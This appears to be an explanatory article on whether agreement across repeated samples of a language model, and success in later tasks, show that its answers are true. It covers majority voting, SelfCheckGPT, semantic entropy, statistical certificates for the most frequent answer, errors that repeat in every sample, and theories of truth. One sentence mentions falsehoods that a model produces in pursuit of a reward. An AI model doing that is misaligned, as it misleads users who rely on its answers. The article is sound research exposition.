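# Self-consistency and downstream success as evidence that language model outputs are true

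## What it would mean to certify an output as true

A language model is a program that, after training on large amounts of text, produces text in reply to a request. When people cannot look up the right answer, two signs they use to judge a model's output are self-consistency and downstream success. Self-consistency means giving the same answer when someone asks the same question repeatedly. Downstream success is a good result in a later task that used the output, such as a passed test or a solved problem. Suppose a local historian asks a model in twenty separate conversations what year a village railway station closed, and gets 1964 every time. The railway's records burned long ago, nobody present remembers the closure, and she has to decide whether to print the date.

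She lacks the ground truth, meaning the correct answer established independently of the model. It may be unavailable because the record has been lost or the event hasn't happened yet. Checking may take more time than the answer is worth, as when an engineer would need a week to audit a long program. The answer may also be in a confidential file, such as a patient's notes or a firm's unpublished accounts.

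The simplest kind of output is a factual claim, like the closing date. A solution (a program, a proof, a timetable) is correct if it meets the conditions of the problem, and sometimes a machine can check those directly. A forecast has no ground truth yet, and if it gives a 70% chance of rain, no single day can confirm or refute it. An explanation usually contains many claims, some of which may be true and others false. Even deciding whether two outputs agree can be hard, because two explanations can reach the same conclusion and differ in every sentence. Agreement was trivial to check in the multiple-choice tests of *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) because each answer was one letter.

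### From a question to a distribution over answers

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The system then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text and starts again. The temperature $T$ controls how strongly sampling favours the most probable token. If two tokens have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 at $T=1$, they have about 0.69 and 0.31 at $T=0.5$, and about 0.55 and 0.45 at $T=2$. At temperature 0 the system always takes the most probable token.

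Each token limits what can sensibly follow, so an early draw can send the whole reply down a different path. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) traces to this path-dependence the fact that one question can get inconsistent answers on different occasions. Many paths also lead to the same place. Following *Accurate and Consistent Graph Model Generation from Text with Large Language Models* (2025), one can treat a reply as a pair, a line of reasoning $r$ and a final answer $a$, and add up over the reasoning:

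$$P(a \mid \text{question}) = \sum_r P(r, a \mid \text{question})$$

The result is a probability distribution over answers. Its mode is the most probable answer. The historian can estimate the mode from her twenty conversations, each of which is one draw from the distribution.

In practice replies can differ even at temperature 0. Computers round when they add numbers, so the order of addition affects the last digits. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the order changes mainly because a server processes requests in batches, and the batch size depends on how many other people are using it at that moment. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that such numerical variation hardly moves token probabilities near 0 or 1 but matters between about 0.2 and 0.8, where rival tokens are in play. With exact repeats at temperature 0, *Quantifying non deterministic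 drift in large language models* (2026) found distinct outputs in roughly 24% of runs for the small model gpt-4o-mini and 9% for llama3.1-8b. At 0.7 nearly every run was new. (Those figures count any difference in wording, so they overstate how often the answer itself changed.)

Users often cannot choose the temperature. GPT-5 has no temperature setting, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025). Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error for any non-default temperature, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform* (2026). Setting a non-default temperature can also fail on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026).

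None of this guarantees that the most common answer is true. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. The disagreement among these answers shows that the model was guessing. They also asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials the same model answered 2 or 3, although the word has only one.

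Kalai and colleagues proved that a model can be expected to produce some falsehoods even if its training text contains none. Their argument turns the model into a classifier. Take a test set that is half true statements from the training distribution and half random plausible errors, and count a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of plausible errors. Then the model's rate of false statements satisfies

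$$\text{err} \ge 2\cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

where $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of the test set that the classifier gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid statements, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration, which they argue is small after pretraining, the first stage of training. Every true birthday has 364 false rivals, so the second term is tiny. A birthday that is missing from the training text follows no pattern that would distinguish it from the false ones, so the first term is large. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, they expect a model at this stage to be wrong on at least 20% of birthdays. Later training could teach it to decline such questions, but most benchmarks give "I don't know" no credit, so guessing pays.

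### True, reliable, supported, certified

One might make four favorable claims about the answer "1964", and they are easy to confuse. The first is that the answer is true, meaning that the station closed in 1964. The second is that it comes from a model that is reliable on average, perhaps one that gets nine in ten questions of this kind right. Reliability is a property of a model on a class of questions, so this particular answer could still be wrong.

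An observation is evidence for an answer if it is more probable when the answer is true than when it is false. A certificate for an answer is an upper bound on the chance of error that holds with a stated probability under stated assumptions. An example is "with 95% confidence, at most 5% of unanimous answers to questions drawn in this way are false".

An answer can have any of these without the others. A lucky guess can be true without any evidence to support it. A false answer can have good evidence and even a valid certificate, since a 5% bound allows one covered answer in twenty to be wrong. A certificate would give the historian a figure for the risk she runs in printing the date, provided the assumptions hold.

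### What twenty repetitions are worth

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a probability. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Let $H$ be "the model's most frequent answer is true" and $E$ be "all twenty samples agree". Then

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\neg H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \neg H)}$$

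or, in words, posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the sign is if the output is true than if it is false, and it measures the strength of the evidence.

Suppose the model's most frequent answer is true for 300 of 400 questions about local history, so the prior odds are 3:1. If the samples are unanimous for 90% of the true answers and 30% of the false ones, the likelihood ratio is 3 and the posterior odds are 9:1. That is a probability of 90%, which matches the counts of 270 unanimous true answers and 30 unanimous false ones. If the questions are so obscure that the model is right on only 10% of them, the same likelihood ratio raises the odds from 1:9 to 1:3, and a unanimous answer is still false three times in four.

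The likelihood ratio depends heavily on its denominator, $P(E \mid \neg H)$, which is how often a false answer would have repeated just as consistently. At temperature 0 almost any answer repeats, true or false, so the ratio is close to 1 and the historian's twenty conversations provide almost no evidence that the answer is true. At higher temperatures, the case for self-consistency assumes that independent samples disagree when a model is unsure, as Althoubi (2026) explains in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. Althoubi switched a reasoning mode on and off in otherwise identical models, and in all ten comparisons two wrong answers were more likely to coincide with reasoning on. Agreement can still be evidence under those conditions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a positive correlation between agreement and correctness in all twelve test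 settings, though never above 0.6, so accepting all high-agreement answers would let many wrong ones through.

The historian can use her samples alone to certify a lower bound on the probability that the model answers "1964". If that probability were below 0.86, the chance of twenty independent draws all giving "1964" would be less than 5%. So she can state with 95% confidence that the probability is at least 0.86. This bound is valid, but it applies to the model's distribution over answers. *CITE* (2026) develops statistical guarantees of this type for repeated answers and explicitly distinguishes them from the correctness of the answer.

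More samples do not close the gap. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) defines a vote margin for a question $x$:

$$\Delta_x = p_x(y) - \max_{a \neq y} p_x(a)$$

Here $p_x$ is the model's distribution over answers and $y$ is the true answer. As the number of samples grows, majority voting (sampling several answers and returning the most frequent) converges to the true answer if the margin is positive, or to a false answer if that is the mode. Computing the margin requires knowing $y$. To bound the chance of error, someone must check at least some answers against the facts.

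### What it is for the date to be true

Talk of "the facts" already leans towards one theory of truth, and the choice of theory affects how much agreement and success could ever amount to. On the correspondence theory, in the slogan that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006) gives it, a belief is true if and only if it corresponds to a fact. The date is true if the station closed in 1964, whatever any model returns and however well a book containing it sells. Agreement and usefulness can then only be signs of truth. (*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* raises a prior doubt, since a string of words without meaning cannot be true or false. But the historian's readers will take the printed sentence in its ordinary sense, and that sentence is true or false.)

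The coherence theory is meant to explain what truth is, not only how to test for it. It holds that a belief is true if and only if it belongs to a coherent system of beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* sets out an argument for it by Brand Blanshard. He argued that if truth were correspondence with reality, coherence would not be a test of truth, because even a perfectly coherent set of beliefs might not match reality. Since he held that coherence is the test of truth, he concluded that truth cannot be correspondence. Nicholas Rescher replied that this argument works only if coherence is an infallible test, which is even stronger than a certificate in the sense used above. If coherence is instead good but fallible evidence of truth, we should expect coherent beliefs to sometimes fail to match reality.

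A different objection goes back to Bertrand Russell. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, even "Jane Austen was hanged for murder" coheres with some set of propositions. Coherentists answer that the set has to be one that people actually believe, and nobody believes that one. Critics add that either Austen wrote ten sentences on 17 November 1807 or she did not, though no belief about the number will ever cohere with anything we know. Coherentists reply that this begs the question, because it assumes that a proposition can be true without cohering with any system of beliefs. Even if they are right, the theory gives the historian little support, because its better versions define coherence as entailment or mutual explanatory support among different propositions, and the historian's twenty samples all repeat the same one.

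According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, most modern coherentists claim only that coherence justifies a belief. They either accept correspondence as the account of truth or take the notion of truth for granted. On their view, coherence is a sign of truth, and how strong a sign it is remains open to argument.

Pragmatists connect truth with inquiry and action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019) distinguishes three classic versions. For Charles Sanders Peirce, a true opinion is the one that everyone who inquires is bound to settle on in the end. William James called truth "only the expedient in the way of our thinking", by which he meant expedient in the long run and on the whole. John Dewey applied the word "true" only to judgments that have come through controlled inquiry, so for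 him an untested claim is neither true nor false.

The standard objection to defining truth as usefulness, due to Russell and Arthur Lovejoy, is that some false beliefs are useful and some true ones are useless. Suppose the historian gives 1964 as the station's closing year in an application for a grant open to any station closed before 1970. If the station really closed in 1966, the application still succeeds. One could instead treat usefulness as a criterion of truth, but critics reply that a criterion presupposes an account of what it is a criterion for. Russell also thought it was often harder to establish that a belief is useful than that it is true. Some pragmatists, including Cheryl Misak, answer that they never meant to define truth, only to trace what calling something true commits us to in practice. Susan Haack points out that the classical pragmatists would have rejected the split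 between definition and criterion.

Even under the classical pragmatist theories, a single success is far from enough to make a claim true. For Peirce, a true opinion is one that would survive indefinite investigation, and for James it is one that proves useful over the long run. A grant officer who never checked the date has not shown that the claim about it meets either standard.

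## Agreement across repeated samples

The historian compared her twenty answers by eye. Since 2022, researchers have built methods that automate this comparison, some to choose an answer and others to flag doubtful ones. None of these methods uses a record of the facts, and most need only the model's output text.

### Voting on the final answer

Majority voting over written-out reasoning comes from Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. (They called the method itself "self-consistency", and many later papers use the word in that sense.) The prompt first shows the model a few worked examples, eight in the case of arithmetic, which lead it to write out its reasoning before it answers. Researchers call this chain-of-thought prompting. The model then produces many replies to the same question at a temperature above zero;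 Wang and colleagues sampled 40. Finally a short program picks the answer out of each reply, for instance the number after the words "The answer is", ignores the reasoning, and counts:

$$\hat a = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\{a_i = a\}$$

Here $m$ is the number of replies, $a_i$ is the answer in reply $i$, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{a_i = a\}$ equals 1 if that answer is $a$ and 0 otherwise. The winner $\hat a$ is the answer with the most votes, even if that is fewer than half.

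"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" gives the example of a cyclist who rides 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The question is how far apart the stops are. When Google's PaLM-540B took the most probable token at every step, it left out the last 15 miles and answered 40. One sampled reply computed 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20, which also gives 25. Both replies count as votes for 25, although they reached it by different steps.

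On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, voting raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the model's probability for the whole reply, adjusted for length, made almost no difference (74.1%), because the model gave right and wrong solutions similar probabilities. Wang and colleagues also found that the agreement rate, the share of samples that give the winning answer, correlated strongly with accuracy on GSM8K. They suggested using low agreement as a sign that the model is uncertain.

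Voting did not help on every task. LaMDA-137B, another Google model, scored 8.2% at joining the last letters of several words, both with a single answer and with a vote over forty. Voting on final answers also doesn't check the reasoning behind them. Asked whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the United States, PaLM-540B gave sampled replies that correctly concluded "no" but relied on slightly wrong population figures.

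### Scoring each sentence of a passage

A vote needs short answers that a program can match. For longer text, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, proposed a score for each sentence. The model writes the passage under test at temperature 0, and then 20 more passages in reply to the same request at temperature 1. The method compares each sentence of the first passage with each of the others. Manakul and colleagues tried five ways of comparing, from counting words to asking a language model whether the sampled passage supports the sentence. Asking a model worked best. A "yes" counts as 0, a "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the score of sentence $i$ is the average over the $N$ samples:

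$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_i^n$$

If four of the 20 samples do not support "The station closed in 1964", the sentence scores 0.2. A score near 1 suggests that the model made a sentence up.

The SelfCheckGPT paper tested its method on 238 encyclopedia-style passages written by GPT-3, mostly about people, with all 1,908 sentences labelled for accuracy by hand. Only 27% were fully accurate. SelfCheckGPT scored 93.42 at finding the inaccurate sentences, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve. A perfect detector would score 100 on this measure, and random scoring would get about 72.96, the percentage of sentences that were inaccurate.

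A harder test was to find the wholly invented sentences in passages that were not entirely invented. The score was 53.19, compared with 29.72 for chance. It rose to 65.26 when Manakul and colleagues replaced the 20 samples with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. At least for this kind of error, one paragraph of outside information was more useful than 20 further passages from the same model.

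### Entropy over meanings

Two replies can differ in wording but agree in content, so in 2023 Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed measuring a model's uncertainty over meanings instead of strings of words. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea into a general method for detecting errors.

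Their method samples ten answers to a question $x$ and sorts them into clusters. Two answers go into the same cluster if each entails the other in the context of the question, and a second language model makes that judgment. The probability of a cluster $c$ is the sum of the probabilities of the word sequences $s$ in it, and the semantic entropy is the entropy of the clusters:

$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x), \qquad SE(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x)\,\log P(c \mid x)$$

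If the model's probabilities are hidden, the entropy can be computed from the share of samples in each cluster instead. Farquhar and colleagues found that this discrete version performed about as well. Suppose the historian samples ten answers. If they all give 1964, even in different words, the entropy is 0. If eight give 1964, one gives 1965 and one gives 1966, it is about 0.64. If all ten give different years, it reaches its maximum of 2.30.

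Farquhar and colleagues judged the score by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, its AUROC averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed over exact wordings. The method can separate answers that agree. When some replies gave the launch date of a television service as 1 October 1998 and others gave only 1998, it put them in separate clusters and wrongly flagged the answer as a probable error.

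"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" describes a method for catching confabulations, which it defines as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with the random seed. Asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model that confabulates may name the right protein variant one time and a similar one the next. The paper excludes systematic failures of reasoning, falsehoods that a model produces in pursuit of a reward, and answers that are consistently wrong because the training data contained a common misconception. It therefore cautions that the method "does not guarantee factuality".

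All these scores are dated. PaLM, GPT-3 and the LLaMA 2 family that Farquhar and colleagues tested were strong systems in their day, but much better ones have replaced them, and the same percentages may not hold for current models. The methods themselves are still widely used.

### Why agreement should indicate truth

The case for these methods rests on two premises. The first is that a hard problem usually has several routes to its right answer, so replies with correct reasoning tend to agree even when their reasoning differs. The second is that mistakes vary widely and lead to many different wrong answers. If both premises hold, many replies rarely share the same false answer, so the denominator of the likelihood ratio is small and agreement is strong evidence of truth.

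Voting across samples relies mainly on the premise that wrong answers scatter. Suppose a single sample is right 40% of the time. If the wrong samples spread evenly over twelve answers, each of those answers has a probability of 5%, and a vote of forty samples returns the correct answer more than 99% of the time. If the wrong samples all give the same answer, that answer has a probability of 60%, and the vote is correct only about 10% of the time. Wang and colleagues proposed the scattering of errors as a hypothesis, and it has to be checked for each kind of question.

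The argument also needs a different form for plain facts, since there aren't several ways to work out when a village station closed. Manakul and colleagues base their version on training. A model trained on text that repeats a fact many times gives one continuation a high probability. After "Lionel Messi is a", for example, "footballer" is much more probable than "carpenter". After "John Smith is a", the probabilities of different continuations are nearly equal, so samples diverge. This explains why samples disagree when the model hasn't learned a fact, but a false statement that the training text repeats as often as a true one would produce agreement too.

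Recent evidence supports agreement as a sign that an answer is right. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) audited the version of Apple's small on-device language model that is open to outside developers. The model's stated confidence was about 99% almost regardless of whether its answer was right. A classifier using fifteen features visible to users, such as length, hedging and stated confidence, reached an AUROC of only 0.548 in separating confident right answers from confident wrong ones. Pandey and colleagues then compared signals available from a single output with agreement among five samples.

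| Signal | Trivia questions (AUROC) | Word problems (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.529 | 0.519 |
| Hedging in the reasoning | 0.543 | 0.590 |
| Length of the reply | 0.513 | 0.680 |
| Agreement of five samples | 0.749 | 0.789 |

Withholding an answer whenever the samples disagreed raised the accuracy of the remaining answers from 43% to 83%. By Bayes' rule, agreement was about 6.5 times as likely when the answer was correct as when it was wrong, which makes it substantial evidence of correctness. The method required extra computation and left more questions unanswered, and 17% of the remaining answers were still wrong.

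A different kind of support comes from the difficulty of problems. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, sampled answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems that its makers had graded into five levels. The gap between the leading answer and the runner-up, measured against the noise in the votes, was generally smaller on the harder levels, although the models had no access to the grades. (The models had gone through extra training that rewarded a large gap, so the exact values may not carry over to ordinary models.)

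### What a vote converges to

*Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* also bounds how fast a vote converges to the mode, whether the mode is true or false. The proposition, which calls voting a "mode amplifier", uses a measure of the distance between two probabilities:

$$B(u,v) = -\log\left(1 - (\sqrt{u} - \sqrt{v})^2\right)$$

This is 0 when $u = v$ and grows as they move apart. Let $p(a)$ be the probability that a single sample gives answer $a$, let $y$ be the truth, and suppose the model has at most $m$ distinct answers to the question. If the truth is the mode and $a_2$ is the most probable wrong answer, then after $b$ independent samples

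$$P(\text{vote} \ne y) \le (m-1)\,e^{-b\,B(p(y),\,p(a_2))}$$

If a false answer $a^*$ is the mode,

$$P(\text{vote} = y) \le e^{-b\,B(p(a^*),\,p(y))}$$

The exponent comes from comparing two answers with probabilities $u > v$. Let $D$ be the lead of the more probable answer after $b$ samples. For any $t \ge 1$, $t^{-D}$ is at least 1 whenever $D \le 0$, so the probability that $D \le 0$ is at most the expected value of $t^{-D}$. Each sample multiplies that expected value by $1 - u - v + u/t + vt$. This factor is smallest at $t = \sqrt{u/v}$, where it equals $1 - (\sqrt{u} - \sqrt{v})^2$, and raising it to the power $b$ gives $e^{-bB(u,v)}$. When the true answer is the mode, it must outnumber each of the other answers, so the bound adds up $m-1$ such terms. When a false answer is the mode, the true answer can win only if it at least ties with that answer, so a single term is enough.

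Say the truth has probability 0.40 and the leading wrong answer 0.20. Then $B$ is about 0.035, and after 100 samples the bound on the chance of a wrong result is about 0.03 times the number of possible wrong answers. With five wrong answers that is 0.15, and after 200 samples it is below 0.005. (The bound is cautious. The chance that the truth loses or ties with the 0.20 answer after 100 samples is really about half a percent.)

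If the two probabilities are swapped, so that the false answer has 0.40 and the true answer 0.20, extra samples make the result more stable but also more likely to be wrong. The chance that the vote gives the true answer is at most about 0.03 after 100 samples, compared with 0.20 for a single sample.

The same work counted votes on MATH-500 for OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with nine samples per problem and a limit of 1,024 tokens per sample. A wrong answer got more votes than the right one on 28.4% of problems for gpt-4.1-mini and 27.2% for Qwen. In 6.6% of all problems for each model, a wrong answer won even though at least one sample was right. None of the nine samples was right in the other cases, which made up 21.8% of all problems for gpt-4.1-mini and 20.6% for Qwen.

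With only nine votes per problem, the correct answer may have been the model's most common answer on some of those problems and lost by chance. The token limit may also have cut off long solutions before they reached an answer. Both models are well behind current ones, which solve more of these problems. But more samples could not have eliminated the errors, because as the number of samples grows, the error rate of voting over a set of questions tends towards the share on which the model's most common answer is wrong, plus a little for ties.

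A method that can identify a right answer has no such floor. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares voting with "best-of-$n$", which samples $n$ answers and returns the one that a separate scorer rates highest. Let $\Delta$ again be the right answer's lead over the most probable wrong answer. To be right with probability $1 - \delta$, voting needs at most about $2\log(1/\delta)/\Delta^2$ samples, and best-of-$n$ needs at most $2\log(1/\delta)/\Delta$ if the scorer always rates the right answer highest. At 95% confidence, these limits are about 150 and 30 samples for a lead of 0.2, and about 15,000 and 300 for a lead of 0.02. Best-of-$n$ could succeed even where $\Delta$ is zero or negative, since the right answer needs to appear only once, but it depends on a scorer that can already identify right answers.

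Two models with the same average accuracy on single answers can gain different amounts from voting. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) shows this for questions with two possible answers. If both models are right 80% of the time, one might always get the same 80% of questions right and the rest wrong. Voting leaves its accuracy at 80%, and since it agrees with itself on every question, agreement doesn't help identify which answers are true. For the other model, each answer to any question might independently have an 80% chance of being right. A majority vote over three answers then raises its accuracy to 89.6%, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the number of votes grows.

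Someone who knows the right answers can tell these two models apart with two samples per question, but not with one. The first model's two answers are always both right or both wrong. The second model gives two right answers on 64% of questions, one on 32% and none on 4%. Liu proves that these proportions guarantee a gain from voting with three samples exactly when pairs with one right answer are more than twice as common as pairs with none. In Liu's experiments on two sets of yes-or-no language questions, one model was less accurate than another on single answers but more accurate when voting was used for both.

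### Certificates for the most frequent answer

The bounds so far require knowing the probability of each answer, but a user sees only the votes. A user who keeps sampling until one answer looks clearly ahead will sometimes stop when that lead is due to chance. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan designed a stopping rule, the Martingale Majority Certificate, that accounts for this.

The rule works like a sequence of bets. The user starts with one unit of money and, before each sample, notes the current leader A and the runner-up B, and picks a number $\theta$ between ½ and 1. A sample of A multiplies the money by $2\theta$, a sample of B multiplies it by $2(1-\theta)$, and anything else leaves it unchanged. If A is no more probable than B, the money cannot grow on average, and a theorem Jean Ville proved in 1939 implies that the chance of it ever reaching $1/\varepsilon$ is at most $\varepsilon$. With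 $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the target is 20 units. A parallel bet compares A with all the remaining answers combined. When both bets have reached the target, sampling stops and the rule certifies A.

The guarantee is

$$P(\hat c \ne c^\star) \le \varepsilon$$

where $\hat c$ is the certified answer and $c^\star$ is the mode of the model's distribution. It holds at whatever moment the rule happens to stop, which statisticians call anytime validity.

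Take again an answer with probability 0.40 and a runner-up with 0.20. With $\theta = 2/3$, each vote for A multiplies the money by 4/3 and each vote for B by 2/3. Reaching 20 units typically takes about 53 votes for one or the other, or about 88 samples in all. But if the remaining 0.40 is scattered over rare answers, A is exactly as probable as those answers combined. The parallel bet then has no advantage, and the chance that the rule ever stops is at most 5%, although A is clearly the mode. (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan also give an extended version that bets against more of the runners-up individually.)

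*CITE*, whose first version dates from May 2026, handles such scattered answers better. It doesn't require A to outweigh all the rare answers together. It checks that the target answer beats the current runner-up, and that a lower bound on the target's probability exceeds an upper bound on the probability of any answer that has not yet appeared. The upper bound after $t$ samples is the smallest $u$ for which

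$$\frac{(1-u)^t}{u} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{3}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, twenty samples limit any unseen answer to a probability of about 0.24, and a hundred samples limit it to about 0.07. The method needs no list of possible answers, and the bound on the expected number of samples depends on the target's probability and its lead, not on how many other answers exist. But it requires the user to name the target before sampling. If the historian picked 1964 because it was the most common answer in her twenty samples, she would need fresh samples to certify it.

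### When samples share their reasoning

Both certificates assume that the samples are independent draws from one distribution. Separate conversations with the same question and settings come close to meeting this assumption. Many efficient systems instead generate one opening stretch of reasoning and continue it in many ways. In *Realized versus Population Reliability*, Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026) analyse what a certificate covers in that case.

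Suppose the historian's software writes one opening paragraph and continues it twenty times. About 30% of the time, the paragraph leads nearly every continuation to 1964, and the rest of the time it leads nearly every one to 1966. The most common answer across fresh conversations is therefore 1966, but in that 30% of cases a stopping rule with an error level of 5% will certify 1964. The certificate is correct about the paragraph the software happened to write. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe call the claim about that paragraph the realized claim, and the claim about the model's average behaviour the population claim.

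Their model of the problem splits the variance of a vote into a part between openings, $\sigma_B^2$, and a part within them, $\sigma_W^2$. Two votes from the same opening then have correlation

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{\sigma_B^2 + \sigma_W^2}$$

and for estimating the average behaviour, $n$ such votes are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. However large $n$ becomes, this stays below $1/\rho$. With $\rho = 0.5$, a thousand continuations of one opening carry less information about the model than two fresh conversations.

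The same arithmetic applies when someone uses votes on individual questions to judge a model's reliability on a whole class of questions, because questions differ in difficulty just as openings differ in direction. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe measured this with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. For each question, they picked an answer in a pilot sample and then tested whether it got more than half of the later votes. On GSM8K, the model's answers agreed so strongly that the distinction between single questions and the whole class made no practical difference. On AIME, a set of competition problems, the chosen answer got less than half of the votes on average, but the test for single questions still issued a certificate on 24% of them. Those certificates may be correct, since the model may favour one answer on those questions, but none of them is evidence that the model is consistent on AIME in general.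 When the test treated each question as one observation, it issued no certificate.

### Certified and true

Even with perfectly independent samples, these certificates concern the mode, the model's most probable answer. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan justify returning the mode on the grounds that it minimizes the expected number of errors if the model's own probabilities are all one has to go on. This is correct as decision theory, but it leaves open whether those probabilities match the facts, which is what a user who can't look up the answer wanted to know.

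No rule based on samples alone can close this gap. The historian could have exactly the same model, with the same probabilities for every answer, in a world where the station closed in 1964 and in one where it closed in 1966. Any rule based only on samples would then certify 1964 equally often in both worlds. If it did so 90% of the time, it would certify a false answer 90% of the time in the second world. To keep the rate of false certificates below 5% in both worlds, it would have to certify 1964 less than 5% of the time even where 1964 is true. Closing the gap requires an assumption that links the model's answers to the facts, such as that its most probable answer is usually right on questions like this one, and testing that assumption requires questions with known answers.

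Cordero-Encinar and Duncan's results fit this. With up to 100 samples per problem, plain voting with Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 62.2% of MATH-500. Their stopping rule at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ was also right on 62.2%, using about 75 samples on average. For a smaller version of the model, plain voting was right on 36.6% and the stopping rule on 36.8%. These figures include problems on which the rule reached its limit without issuing a certificate. The rule reproduced the result of the full vote, including its errors.

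The difference matters most where a mistake can do serious harm. *CITE* gives hospital triage as a motivating case. A model scores how urgently each arriving patient needs care, and the score determines how long the patient waits. A certificate with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ would limit to 1% the chance of certifying a score other than the one the model gives most often. If the model tends to underrate a certain kind of heart attack, it would repeatedly give such patients the same low score, and the certificate for that score would still be valid.

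## How often a stable answer is false

Since 2025 several researchers have used questions with known answers to test the premise that a model's wrong answers differ from one attempt to the next. They do on some kinds of question, but on others a model gives the same false answer nearly every time.

### Errors that repeat in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, gave such errors a definition strict enough to count. They took a model's answer at temperature 0 and then drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. A wrong answer is a consistent error if all 15 samples mean the same thing as the first answer, and an inconsistent error otherwise. (The test for sameness of meaning is the one that semantic entropy uses.)

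The study covered consistent and inconsistent errors in nine models from two families, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3. The models had between 1 and 72 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and answered trivia questions from TriviaQA and science questions from SciQ. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, while the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Larger models also gave more unanimous answers that were right, so their unanimous answers were no less reliable. But consistent errors, which repeating the question cannot expose, made up a larger share of their remaining errors.

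Tan and colleagues then tested four kinds of error detector on each kind of error separately. One used the probability of the answer's tokens, one asked the model whether its answer was true, and one was semantic entropy. The fourth was a probe, a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to recognise errors from the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. These are the AUROC scores for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, with probes that had learned from TriviaQA:

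| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.819 | 0.633 |
| Asking the model | 0.763 | 0.625 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.882 | 0.461 |
| Probe | 0.908 | 0.729 |
| Probe plus a second model | 0.939 | 0.829 |

Semantic entropy's performance drops to about chance on consistent errors almost by definition, because samples agree as fully on these errors as on the most consistent correct answers. The other detectors don't measure agreement, so their drops are more informative. They suggest that a consistent error also resembles a correct answer inside the model.

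The last row shows a partial remedy. Tan and colleagues fed the answer to a second model, trained another probe on that model's hidden states, and combined the two scores. This helps because models often differ in their consistent errors. They compared five models with Qwen2.5-7B, and the one with the most overlap repeated 28.7% of Qwen2.5-7B's consistent errors on SciQ. The method needs labelled answers to train the probes, and it still scores many consistent errors as correct.

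### How closely wrong answers cluster

A definition that requires all samples to match misses cases where most wrong samples coincide. Althoubi measured the degree of clustering with a collision index. Suppose $n$ samples for a problem $p$ are wrong, and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$. Then

$$C(p) = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

The index is the probability that two wrong samples, picked at random, give the same answer. Suppose the station closed in 1964, and eight samples give 1964 twice, 1966 four times, and 1965 and 1967 once each. Six samples are wrong, and 1966 is the only wrong answer that repeats, so the index is $(4 \times 3)/(6 \times 5) = 0.4$. It would be 1 if all six gave 1966 and 0 if they gave six different years.

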